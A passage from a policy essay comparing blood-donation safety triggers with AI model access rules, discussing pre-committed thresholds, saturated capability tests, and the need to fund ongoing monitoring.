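A company could also announce in advance which results will make it tighten or loosen a rule. This would make it harder for the company to explain away bad news about a profitable product. But a trigger based on a small count can easily be set off by cases unrelated to the rule change. If British blood services had promised to restore the old rule after six new HIV infections among repeat donors in one year, they would have restored it in 2024. Yet the old rule would probably have accepted most of those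 donors, and the count fell to at most one the following year.

For blood, such a count should start an investigation before anyone changes the rule. If an attack could spread within hours, an AI company may have to pause access before investigating. In that case, it should say in advance what evidence it would need to restore access, which the government did not do when it cut off Anthropic's models in June.

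Capability tests can also trigger changes to access rules. A company could promise that approvals won't carry over to a new model that passes a test its predecessor failed. AISI's hardest network would have worked as such a test when OpenAI moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. It is much less useful now that the best models always pass it, because it can't show whether the next one is more dangerous.

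Somebody therefore has to keep building and funding harder tests. Even established monitoring can end, as blood services have found. AABB's *Ensuring Optimal Blood Safety at All Times* mentions that Canada's long-running program tracking harm from transfusions has closed. A British project that checked whether transfusions had spread the human form of mad cow disease lost its dedicated funding in March 2025. A trigger can't work without the figure it is based on, so the rule should also specify who will review access when the monitoring stops.
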